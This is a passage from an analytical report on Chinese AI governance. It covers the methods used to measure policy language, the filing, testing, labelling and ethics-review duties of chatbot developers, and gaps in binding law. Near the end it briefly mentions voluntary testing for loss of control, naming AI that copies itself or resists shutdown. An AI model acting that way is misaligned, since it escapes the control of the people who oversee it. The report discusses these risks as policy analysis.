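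There is also evidence that scholars have influenced official texts. The clearest case is the 2023 rule on generative AI, which changed after scholars published objections to the draft. Agile governance is probably another. Xue's expert committee adopted it as a principle in 2019, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. In its 2025 white paper on national security, the Council promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for emerging technologies, including AI.

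Zhang and colleagues credit the 2024 article by Xue, Jia and Zhao with setting out the intellectual foundation for "classified and graded regulation" (分类分级监管). Officials may have taken a better theory of grading from the article, but they can't have taken the idea itself, because official texts had called for grading since 2021, in the CAC's algorithm rule and the position paper on military AI.

Zhu raised a similar doubt about legislation. Scholars called for binding rules and the government then issued some, but it was also tightening control over technology companies and may have wanted the rules anyway. Expert support alone doesn't seem to be enough to get a law passed, since the legislature has adopted neither of the two draft AI laws.

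The World Internet Conference may offer scholars a more direct route to policymakers, since the CAC organises it. Its 2025 expert report called for joint work on uncontrollable risks to "human survival and development", and TC260 used the same phrase in its 2026 Framework. But an expert commentary on the CAC's website had also linked the 2025 Framework to threats to human survival, so it is hard to say who borrowed from whom. Concordia AI also notes that official summaries of the 2025 conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

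## Do studies of the documents show ethics language giving way?

No published study appears to test directly whether risk management is replacing ethics in Chinese official texts. Researchers have counted, scored and sorted these texts many times, but mostly to learn what China's AI policy promotes or how complete each policy is. Their results suggest that most Chinese AI policy is about technology and industry, and that neither ethics nor risk has taken up much of it.

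### Four ways to measure a change in language

The simplest measure is relative word frequency, the number of times a term appears in a year's documents divided by the total number of words in them. If "ethics" (伦理) appears 300 times in 200,000 words, its relative frequency is 0.15%. This division is needed because Chinese officials publish far more about AI now than they did in 2017. The measure shows whether a word has become rarer, but not whether drafters use it differently. It counts "ethics" once in a call to "respect ethics" and once in a rule that gives an ethics committee 30 days to decide. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so software has to estimate where each word ends, and a researcher has to decide whether "data security" (数据安全) counts as a use of *anquan*.

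A topic model identifies groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% industry and 10% ethics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The researcher chooses the number of topics and usually names them. Topic models can reveal themes that nobody thought to look for and track them over time, but they are poor at detecting small themes. If a few dozen documents are mostly about industry, the model may put ethics and risk in a single "governance" topic, and it would then not show a shift from one to the other.

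Policy-consistency scoring, usually called the PMC (Policy Modeling Consistency) index, rates a policy document against a checklist. Researchers write about 40 yes-or-no questions in nine groups, such as content, incentives and target actors. They score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, average the scores within each group, and add the nine averages, so the maximum score is 9. The index can show whether a document covers a subject, but it can't distinguish a slogan from a procedure, because one sentence on risk scores the same as a testing manual.

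In hand coding, people read each passage and label it according to written definitions. This is slow, and the results depend heavily on the definitions. But a careful reader can tell the two senses of *anquan* apart and notice who must do what, and by when. A language model can do some of this work, though Nan Jiang's thesis on academic articles showed how unreliable a small model can be on Chinese texts.

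### What the policy-consistency studies found

Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Structural consistency in AI governance*, collected 54 central-government policies from 2016 to August 2025, close to the period in question. But they merged all 54 into one file before counting words, so their counts can't show change over time. The most common terms were "artificial intelligence", "technology", "data", "development" and "application". "Security" was in the top twenty, while "risk" was at the edge of their network of related terms. Risk management doesn't appear to dominate these policies, although the file includes plans for schools and industry, which would dilute any shift towards it.

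They scored only five of the policies, all from 2022 to 2025. None of their 43 questions is about ethics, even though they had identified ethics as a theme before writing the checklist. One question is whether a policy refers to preventing or governing risk, and the answers, in order of date, were no, yes, yes, no and yes. The two policies that scored "no" were about finding new uses for AI and teaching it in schools, so the answers reflect the subject of each policy more than its date.

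Zhang and colleagues' choice of documents would also make it hard to add a comparison over time. They sensibly left out leaders' speeches, but they also left out every text that had expired or been superseded. If officials had cut the ethics language from a rule when they revised it, the collection would contain only the revised rule, so it wouldn't show the cut.

*Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 115 national, provincial and municipal texts, dated 2015 to April 2025 and totalling more than 840,000 words. Among its 60 most frequent terms, "technology" appears 4,301 times, "application" 4,130 times and "security" 851 times, or about once per thousand words. Neither "ethics" nor "risk" is on the list, so each probably appears fewer than 508 times, the count for the last term listed. This is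 the best available evidence that both are minor themes, but the counts again combine the whole decade, so they can't show change over time.

Liu and colleagues scored 14 of these texts. The average was 6.65 out of 9, and the 2017 development plan came first with 8.15. The science ministry committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 came ninth with 6.15, which shows how badly the method suits this question. Under "policy focus", the checklist covers applying technology, developing industry, building up resources and constructing intelligent systems. The Norms scored 0.25 there, losing points for not promoting industry, and the checklist had no question about ethics on which they could gain any.

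Liu and colleagues also set out to compare China with Europe and the United States, but they scored no foreign texts. They offer only a few remarks based on earlier literature, including that Europe has put AI ethics into law more successfully. They conclude that Chinese policies are weak on ethical oversight. That may well be true, since most of the texts they scored are not legally binding, but their checklist can't support the conclusion because it doesn't cover ethics. Their table of sample policies also wrongly lists the science ministry as the author of the CAC's 2023 rule on generative AI and TC260's 2021 guide on ethical risks, so anyone who used it to study how the change of author affected the language would get the wrong answer.

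Liu and colleagues gave the 2023 rule 7.43 out of 9 and called it "good", while Zhang and colleagues gave it 6.84 out of 10 and called it only "qualified". Since both teams scored the same rule, the difference comes from the checklists and the people who filled them in. A change of similar size between two years would therefore mean little unless the same people had used the same checklist throughout. An earlier PMC study of 31 central and local documents, *我国人工智能政策特征与PMC模型量化评价研究* ("The characteristics of China's AI policies and their evaluation with the PMC model"), likewise found a focus on research and innovation, and recommended stronger regulation.

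### Topics, keywords and hand counts

Su Dani, Feng Guohe and Pi Sisi (2024) applied a topic model to 66 national, provincial and ministerial texts in *我国人工智能政策语义、主题特征与演化研究* ("The semantics, topics and evolution of China's AI policies"). The model combined LDA with BERT, a language model that accounts for a word's context. The main theme they found was integrating AI into different fields, followed by basic research and turning results into products. They mention risk governance in their summary only as something China should take seriously while seeking practical benefits. The study covers how themes changed, but it came out in January 2024, before any edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework and before most of the national standards on generative AI.

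Su and colleagues also found that most of the policies relied on "demand-side" tools, which create a market for AI, for example through government purchasing. But Zang, Ding and Li, in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, found that "supply-side" tools dominated and demand-side ones were rare. Both teams studied national and provincial policies. If researchers can't agree on whether a policy creates demand or supply, they will probably struggle to agree on whether a sentence about "controllable" AI belongs under ethics or risk. Zang and colleagues also found that the policies emphasized economic and social goals much more than national security, which is surprising given how often Chinese leaders raise it.

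Keyword data from MERICS shows similar priorities. In its online dashboard, *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading themes of documents that mention AI are the development of particular sectors and the real economy. "Security / safety" and "supervision" also appear, but MERICS combines "security" and "safety" into one entry, so the chart can't show which sense is more common. A separate MERICS chart shows that the share of Party and state documents mentioning AI has risen since 2015, reaching 9% in 2024. Many of those documents presumably mention AI only in passing, which would lower the relative frequency of "AI ethics" even if interest in it had not declined.

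The most relevant hand count is in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural features of China's AI governance policies and ways to improve them"), by Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026). They sorted 42 texts from 2017 to April 2024 by type and found 22 laws and rules, nine plans, six standards and only five statements of principles. They conclude that hard regulation dominates and that there are too few soft constraints, and they want more of them in fast-moving areas such as generative AI.

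These counts don't show that ethics language gave way, because Liu and Yang don't break down the document types by year. Statements of principles could have been rare from the start. Liu and Yang also searched for words such as "data", "network" and "information", which brought in general laws on data and privacy. Of the 64 subject labels they assigned, 35 were for data protection. They also classified the Ethical Norms of 2021, perhaps the best-known Chinese ethics text on AI, as a standard instead of a statement of principles. Moving that one document would raise the number of statements of principles by a fifth.

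They also coded which actors each text covers, which was more useful. Managers, developers and suppliers each received between 34 and 37 labels, but users received only ten. This shows that researchers can code for actors, although a label means only that a text addresses a group, not that anyone in the group has a task an inspector could check.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at the words around *anquan*. They examined official texts from 2023 to 2025 and counted which words appeared within 15 words of each other. To find the pairs that occur together more than chance would predict, they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

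NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. The result is 0 if the words are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The words most strongly associated with *anquan* were "stability" (0.242), "testing" (0.226), "rights and interests" (0.225), "threateningness" (0.214) and "filing" (0.196).

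Two of these five, testing and filing, are procedures, while stability and rights are aims. *Anquan* therefore seems to go with both kinds of language in recent texts, which fits the addition reading better than the replacement reading. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the numbers are low and close together, and Guo and Zhang have no figures from before 2023 to compare them with. They also treat *anquan* as one term, so the texts that link it to stability may be using a different sense from the texts that link it to testing.

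Other studies compare countries rather than years. *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China* (Prenga, 2024) counts words, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) codes 44 American and Chinese documents.

One study, *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), does follow Chinese policy over time. It used a trained classifier to compare pairs of policy directives and judge whether the policy had widened, narrowed or reversed. Under Xi Jinping, up to 2024, it found 1,147 cases in which AI policy widened, 86 in which it narrowed and 18 outright reversals. This suggests that officials add to AI policy far more often than they cut it. But the figures don't separate ethics from other subjects, such as chip subsidies, so they could easily include a few deleted ethical principles. Changes of direction were also much rarer in provincial pairs (1.6%) than in national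 ones (9.7%), so a collection with many provincial texts will tend to make national policy look more stable than it is.

### How the share can fall when nobody drops ethics

Suppose that officials publish two types of AI document. In principles and plans, 2% of the words are about ethics. In technical standards, 0.2% are. These invented figures are for two years in which drafters' habits don't change at all:

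| | 2020: ethics words / all words | Share | 2025: ethics words / all words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and plans | 1,000 / 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 / 50,000 | 2% |
| Technical standards | 40 / 20,000 | 0.2% | 360 / 180,000 | 0.2% |
| All documents | 1,040 / 70,000 | 1.49% | 1,360 / 230,000 | 0.59% |

The share of ethics language in the bottom row fell by 60% only because officials published nine times as much text in technical standards. They wrote just as much about ethics in their principles as before, and the total number of ethics words rose by 31%, which a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would miss.

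The overall share is a weighted average. Each type's share is multiplied by the fraction of all words that the type supplies:

- **2020:** (0.714 × 2%) + (0.286 × 0.2%) = 1.49%
- **2025:** (0.217 × 2%) + (0.783 × 0.2%) = 0.59%

The shares of 2% and 0.2% stay the same, and only the weights change. The overall share would have fallen to 0.65% even if drafters had used ethics words 10% more often in both types of document. A researcher can correct for this by applying the 2020 weights to both years, which gives 1.49% each time and shows no decline.

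A long addition to a single document has the same effect, as with the appendix on agents in the third edition of TC260's Framework.

### An index in which ethics seems to end in 2023

The topic tags in zh-ai-community's online index could easily lead a reader to a different error, concluding that ethics gave way to safety in 2024. The editors give many of the 40 documents a tag such as "Ethics", "Safety", "Data" or "Industry". The four tagged "Ethics" are the governance principles of 2019, the standards guide of 2020, the position paper of 2022 and the ethics review measures of 2023. No later document has that tag, while two from 2024 are tagged "Safety".

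| Date of document | Documents | With any topic tag | Tagged "Ethics" | Tagged "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025–October 2026 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of this is due to changes in tagging, as the third column shows. The editors tagged nearly every document up to 2023, half of those from 2024 and none of those since. Tags for safety, data and industry therefore also stop at the end of 2024, which is not evidence that Chinese officials lost interest in those topics. The first edition of TC260's Framework is tagged "Safety". The third is longer and contains more about safety, but it has no topic tag.

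The absence of ethics tags in 2024 is slightly harder to dismiss, because the editors tagged eight documents from that year and gave none of them "Ethics". If the four ethics tags had been assigned at random among the 17 documents with topic tags, all four would have gone to the earlier group about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real change, and the tags are too rough to support much more. For example, China's 2021 position paper on military AI is tagged "Industry".

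The choice of documents is uneven too. The index leaves out the Ethical Norms of 2021 and the Party's 2022 opinions on science ethics, which would have made ethics look even more prominent in the early years. It also leaves out TC260's 2026 ethics guidelines. It includes the April 2026 rules on AI services that imitate people, which would clearly suit an ethics tag, but the index was no longer adding those tags by then.

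### What a sound test would need

Researchers would first have to compare the same type of document from the same issuer. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) does roughly this with texts from OpenAI alone. On the company's website, "safety" language became more systematic by 2019 and then grew about fivefold in 2023–2024, when it became associated with words such as "risk" and "committee". Ethics had never been an organising theme, so safety language had little to replace. A change of author can't explain this result, though it could explain the results for the Chinese texts.

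Suitable Chinese series include the annual government work reports, the Five-Year Plans and the editions of the Framework. The 2020 and 2024 national guides to AI standards would make a good pair to compare, though the science ministry helped to issue only the 2020 guide. Researchers should also keep drafts and superseded versions, since they can find deletions only by comparing a text with the one it replaced.

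Coders would then label each use of *anquan* as safety, security or unclear. The "unclear" label is important because drafters often leave the meaning open, and forcing a choice would make the texts seem more precise than they are. At least two people should code the same passages without knowing the passages' dates, and should publish how often they agreed. Liu and Yang coded their texts in two rounds to reduce mistakes, but did not report an agreement rate.

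Finally, coders would record whether each passage mentions ethics and whether it names an actor, a test or a deadline. The numbers of passages, not their shares, would help to separate the three readings of the change:

| Type of passage | Replacement | Addition | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, without actor, test or deadline | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Ethics, with at least one of them | Stays low or falls | Stays about the same | Rises |
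| No ethics, with at least one of them | Rises | Rises | Need not change |

General statements about ethics become rarer under both replacement and conversion, so counting slogans alone can't distinguish the two. The middle row can, because if officials are turning ethics into a procedure, more passages should require, for example, a company to hold an ethics review before it releases a product. Coders should also record actors, tests and deadlines separately, because a rule that names a company but gives it no test to pass is only partly risk management. Liu and Yang's 42 texts were few enough to code by hand, so a small team could run this kind of test.

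## What must AI developers in China actually do?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must check its training data, test the model, file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), label its output and handle complaints. Most of these duties come from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures are binding but fairly general. Most of the numerical requirements come from a technical standard that is formally voluntary.

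Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to release it as a free chatbot:

| Step | Main rule | Duty | Enforcer | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Trial measures of 2023 and 2026 | Get a committee's approval, and sometimes outside experts' | Science and industry ministries, sector regulators | Yes |
| Training data | Interim Measures, Article 7; national standard | Use lawful sources, get consent, check samples | CAC and other agencies | Measures yes, standard no |
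| Safety tests | National standard | Reach set pass rates | CAC, through filing | On paper no, in practice largely yes |
| Filing | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Assess the service and file it | CAC, through its local offices | Yes |
| Labelling | Labelling measures and a mandatory standard, 2025 | Mark output visibly and in the file | CAC, industry ministry, police, broadcasting regulator | Yes |
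| Complaints | Interim Measures, Article 15 | Open a channel and publish time limits | CAC and other agencies | Yes |
| Incidents | Interim Measures, Article 14; TC260 guidelines | Stop, correct and report | CAC and other agencies | Measures yes, guidelines no |

The Measures apply to the chatbot because it is open to the public, regardless of how powerful the model is. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If the Hangzhou company built a far more capable model and kept it for its own engineers, the Measures would not require it to test or file that model.

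### Checking the training data

Article 7 requires lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property and, in most cases, consent for the use of personal information. Companies must also take "effective measures" to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. The CAC adopted this softer wording after scholars and companies objected to its draft, and an inspector would struggle to tell when a company had violated it.

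The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is much easier to check. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced TC260's February 2024 document. According to CSET's translation, a company must take a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website, before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" (违法不良), the company may not use that source. After collection, it must sample the data again, with the same limit, and then filter everything that remains.

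An assessor then manually checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, including separatism, pornography, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The same 5% limit therefore applies to political dissent and to insults against disabled people. In the draft of a companion standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, safety also includes both protecting people from physical harm and censoring criticism of Party rule.

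Some of the standard's requirements are vaguer. For example, the company must "reasonably" combine foreign and domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. The standard is stricter about the people who label training data, who must pass an assessment and may not review their own work. At least one reviewer must approve every label used to make the model safer.

The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET mostly translates *anquan* as "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. One change from the 2024 document supports that choice. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 document required a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. The 2025 standard has no separate requirement of that kind, though it calls for regular audits of code and open-source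 components.

### What a 90% pass rate shows

Before testing the model, the company builds a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, which it updates weekly, and the bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The drafters set higher minimums for the risks they cared about most. The company must include at least 200 keywords and 50 questions for each risk under "core socialist values", and at least 100 keywords and 50 questions for each kind of discrimination. For privacy violations, it needs only 20 questions, and there is no minimum number of keywords.

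Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and check the model's answers by hand, then do the same with software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output. The finished chatbot can also block answers with filters, so its users should see fewer failures.

The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

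A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to measure common failures. If 100 fail, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the true failure rate on such questions is probably between 8% and 12%. A model with a true failure rate of 15% would almost never pass the test, while one with a rate of 8% would pass about 99% of the time.

Rare failures are a different matter. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean answers in a row is:

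(1 − *p*)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So even if all 1,000 answers are clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot asked a million such questions a day would give about 3,000 bad answers daily. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, assessors would need about three million clean answers in a row.

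That may be acceptable for rude jokes, but it is inadequate for an answer that could help someone kill many people. The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined, rather than to each one. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch this either. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96%.

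Separate pass marks for each risk would fix part of this problem. The calculations also hold only if the questions are new to the model. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve a model during training, and if the assessment reuses those questions, the score will overstate the model's safety. However, the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the model should fail less often in ordinary use than in the test.

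### Filing with the CAC

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly any public chatbot. The pass rates come from GB/T 45654-2025, not the Measures. GB/T 45654-2025 states in its introduction that it supports filing, registration and testing, although its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference".

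The Hangzhou company files through its local cyberspace office. Its papers typically include a safety assessment, the rules for labelling data, the keyword list and the test questions. The process works more like applying for a licence than notifying the regulator, which is what the word for filing, *bei'an* (备案), suggests. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that officials in Beijing presented a two-month average as an improvement, and a simple notification would not take that long.

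A company that only connects its app to someone else's filed model registers the app with the local office instead of completing the more demanding national filing. In both cases, an app already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can check whether it has been filed or registered.

The official totals have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and the latest come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Notice on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"):

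| | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row is the total at the end of 2025 minus that year's additions. More services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). The 2026 filings include foreign products. *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI Monthly"), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists Apple's and Samsung's among seven AI services for phones that the CAC announced in July.

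These numbers show that companies take filing seriously, but they are weak evidence of how strict the process is. The CAC's notice gives the number of services that completed filing, but not the number that failed or withdrew. A high failure rate would suggest a demanding test, while a very low one might mean that companies prepare well or that the test is easy.

### Labels and complaints

Once the chatbot is public, the company must label the chatbot's output. The 2023 Measures refer to the rules on synthetic media for this. Since 1 September 2025 the company must also follow the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the CAC issued with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

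China's labelling rules require a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, such as a notice beside a text or a spoken warning in a recording. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code. A mandatory national standard sets out the format, so here the technical details also bind the company.

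Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected. This is practical risk management that gives each actor a task. Its weakness is that a screenshot doesn't carry the original file's metadata. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but those who want to deceive others are the least likely to comply.

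The rules on complaints are simpler. The company must provide an easy way to complain and publish its procedure and time limits, though Article 15 lets it set those limits itself. The standard also requires the company to have enough staff to monitor the service and to let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. These requirements are more useful to an ordinary user than a promise of "people-centred" AI, and much easier to enforce.

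### Incidents and penalties

Under Article 14, a company that discovers its chatbot has produced illegal content must stop the output, remove the content, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the chatbot, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, and must also keep records and report to the authorities.

The Measures give no deadline for these reports. Under a separate CAC rule, in force since November 2025, most network operators must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours.

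TC260 has also published emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services. They explain how a provider can sort incidents by type and severity, prepare for them, respond to them and review what went wrong. Xi Jinping called for "emergency response" in April 2025, and these guidelines are the closest thing to a working procedure for it that an ordinary AI company has. But they are voluntary. The binding duty in Article 14 applies when there is illegal content or a user acts illegally, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that misbehaves without producing anything illegal.

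Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the penalties in other laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and sets no fines of its own. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the highest fines under that law to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), though losing its chatbot for a month would probably hurt a large company more.

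The best official figures on enforcement come from a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI that began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted missing filings and labels, weak safety filters and poisoned training data. According to Merits & Tree, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. Huawei began checking apps in its store for filings and labels, which gives small developers another reason to comply.

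The second phase targeted harmful content. Xinhua reported that by early September regulators had removed 5.61 million items and penalised about 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC published seven groups of examples. Six concern social media accounts that posted content such as fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, and crude AI versions of *Journey to the West*. The seventh concerns AI products, some of whose agents had produced pornographic chats. The CAC said it could warn or fine providers that refused to correct the problem, or have their products taken down.

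The totals don't show how many companies paid a fine or how many of the 14,000 products had simply failed to file. Still, the CAC backs its language about safety with large-scale enforcement, though mostly against content and the people who post it.

### Ethics review as a procedure

The company should have completed its ethics review before it began most of this work. The general rules are the trial Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review, which the science ministry (MOST) and nine other bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect that December. They cover companies whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The procedure works roughly as follows:

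1. The company sets up a committee of at least seven people, with experts in the technology, ethics and law and at least one outsider. A company without its own committee can use another institution's.
2. The project's leaders submit their plan, including its risks and how they would control them.
3. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and approval at a meeting needs the votes of two thirds of those present. In an emergency it normally has 72 hours.
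4. If the project is on a national list of riskier research, the authorities appoint at least five outside experts to review the committee's decision. They normally have another 30 days.
5. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list.

Three items on the list concern AI: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk; and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness. The third is very close to the test for filing, so a public chatbot could need the expert re-review as well as filing. A project can skip the re-review when another official approval already covers ethics.

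China now also has ethics review rules specifically for AI. The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services, issued by ten departments and also on a trial basis, took effect on 2 April 2026. The August 2025 draft had kept both the committees and the expert re-review. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The main line of regulation and the compliance limits for human-like AI interaction"), Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that the measures turn abstract principles into procedural requirements that companies can carry out and others can check.

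This is good evidence for the conversion reading, in which ethics itself becomes a procedure. Principles such as fairness used to appear in lists addressed to everyone. The review measures now require a committee to discuss them, vote within 30 days and check the project again later. If this doesn't happen, it is clear who failed to act.

The conversion is incomplete because the committee still has to judge by general principles. It must decide whether a project's risks are reasonable compared with its benefits, but the 2023 measures don't say how much bias or dependence is too much. The committee also isn't very independent, since the company appoints it and most of its members may be employees. A filed chatbot has a public number, but outsiders will seldom see what the committee decided or why. The expert re-review reduces this problem, but only for projects on the list.

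The Party's 2022 opinions on science ethics, which called for these committees, still apply alongside the procedures. Officials have therefore turned part of their ethics language into procedures and kept the rest as principles.

### Companion chatbots and agents

If the Hangzhou company gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a friend, it must also comply with the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service bots without such interaction fall outside the rules.

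The company may not blur the line between person and machine. It may not design the product to replace real social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent, or exploit illness or old age to get people to spend money. It needs a safety assessment, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for children and the elderly. Merits & Tree also lists ethics review among the company's responsibilities, which brings such review into a rule led by the CAC.

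TC260 listed emotional dependence as a social and ethical risk in 2025, and less than a year later addressing it became a legal duty. This is another case of conversion, although some of the new duties are hard to test. An inspector can check whether a chatbot tells users it is a machine, but would find it much harder to prove that its designers meant it to replace real friends.

Dong and Wang (2026) raise related objections in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI services and how to achieve it"). They think the rules define some concepts poorly, leave it unclear which companies are covered, and use too simple a standard for deciding who is vulnerable. They propose taking a user's mental state into account, separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, and requiring a risk assessment in advance. The first proposal makes sense, since a lonely 35-year-old may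 be at greater risk than a 75-year-old who is happy. But to apply it, companies would have to collect sensitive information about users' mental health. The CAC reported that one human-like AI service completed filing in September or October 2026.

Suppose instead that the company turns the chatbot into an agent that can book and pay for train tickets. The official May 2026 opinions on AI agents cover such agents, but "opinions" in China are guidance for government departments and industry, so regulators need other rules to punish a company.

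The existing binding rules fit agents poorly. Article 22 of the 2023 Measures defines generative AI by its ability to produce text, images, audio or video. The rules clearly cover an agent that writes an illegal sentence, but an agent that buys 400 train tickets by mistake has produced hardly any content. Contract, consumer or cybersecurity law might still apply. The CAC's 2026 campaign covered agents, but its published examples concern what the agents displayed and said. Xue Lan's proposed move from "content safety to behaviour safety" has so far gone further in guidance than in binding law.

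### The missing AI law

China still had no general AI law as of 4 November 2026, Caixin reported. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency (NDRC), had promised to speed up "fundamental and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised faster work on laws for data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Justice minister He Rong had said in March that research on AI legislation would move faster in 2026, and the NDRC had made a similar promise in July.

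Also on 4 November, the leaders of the legislature's standing committee reviewed drafts on Antarctica, water, public-interest lawsuits and cross-border corruption, Xinhua reported. The only AI item was the ratification of an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. The drafts under review were already well advanced, so ministries may still have been working on an AI law at an earlier stage. But with no AI bill before that meeting, adoption in 2026 looks very unlikely, and scholars' draft laws remain proposals.

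The main AI provision in an actual law is a short article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It says the state supports AI research and infrastructure and will improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and supervise safety. It covers only what the state does, specifies no agency, test or deadline, and requires nothing of the Hangzhou company. The article is one of the highest-ranking legal texts on AI but also among the most general. It is much less detailed than a voluntary standard that specifies the number of test questions.

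Cities are filling some of the gap. In July 2026, Hangzhou published for comment a draft regulation that would set up risk assessment and emergency response for AI. Xiamen has also published a draft, which includes a chapter on safety governance. *Outlook* magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local governments explore the way for AI legislation") describes such local rules as a trial run for national ones. Both drafts are mainly about promoting the industry, so they may be more useful as preparation for a national law on developing AI than for one on managing its risks.

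Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also of Han Kun, argue in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A full survey of China's AI regulations") that the regulatory system has basically taken shape without a general law. That seems right for a public chatbot. But some of the present rules depend on content or public release. A general law would matter more there, because it could give duties to companies whose models act on users' behalf or are never released.

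## How far do Chinese measures cover dangerous capabilities and loss of control?

No binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, or whether they would resist being shut down. TC260 came closest in February 2024, when it told providers in the forerunner of today's national standard to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for these dangers, and they aren't among the 31 risks that companies now test for before filing a model. In their study of emergency preparedness, Zhang and colleagues find that the current rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

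Chinese institutions do test for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but voluntarily. Most of the published work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, and Concordia AI.

### Red lines and yellow lines

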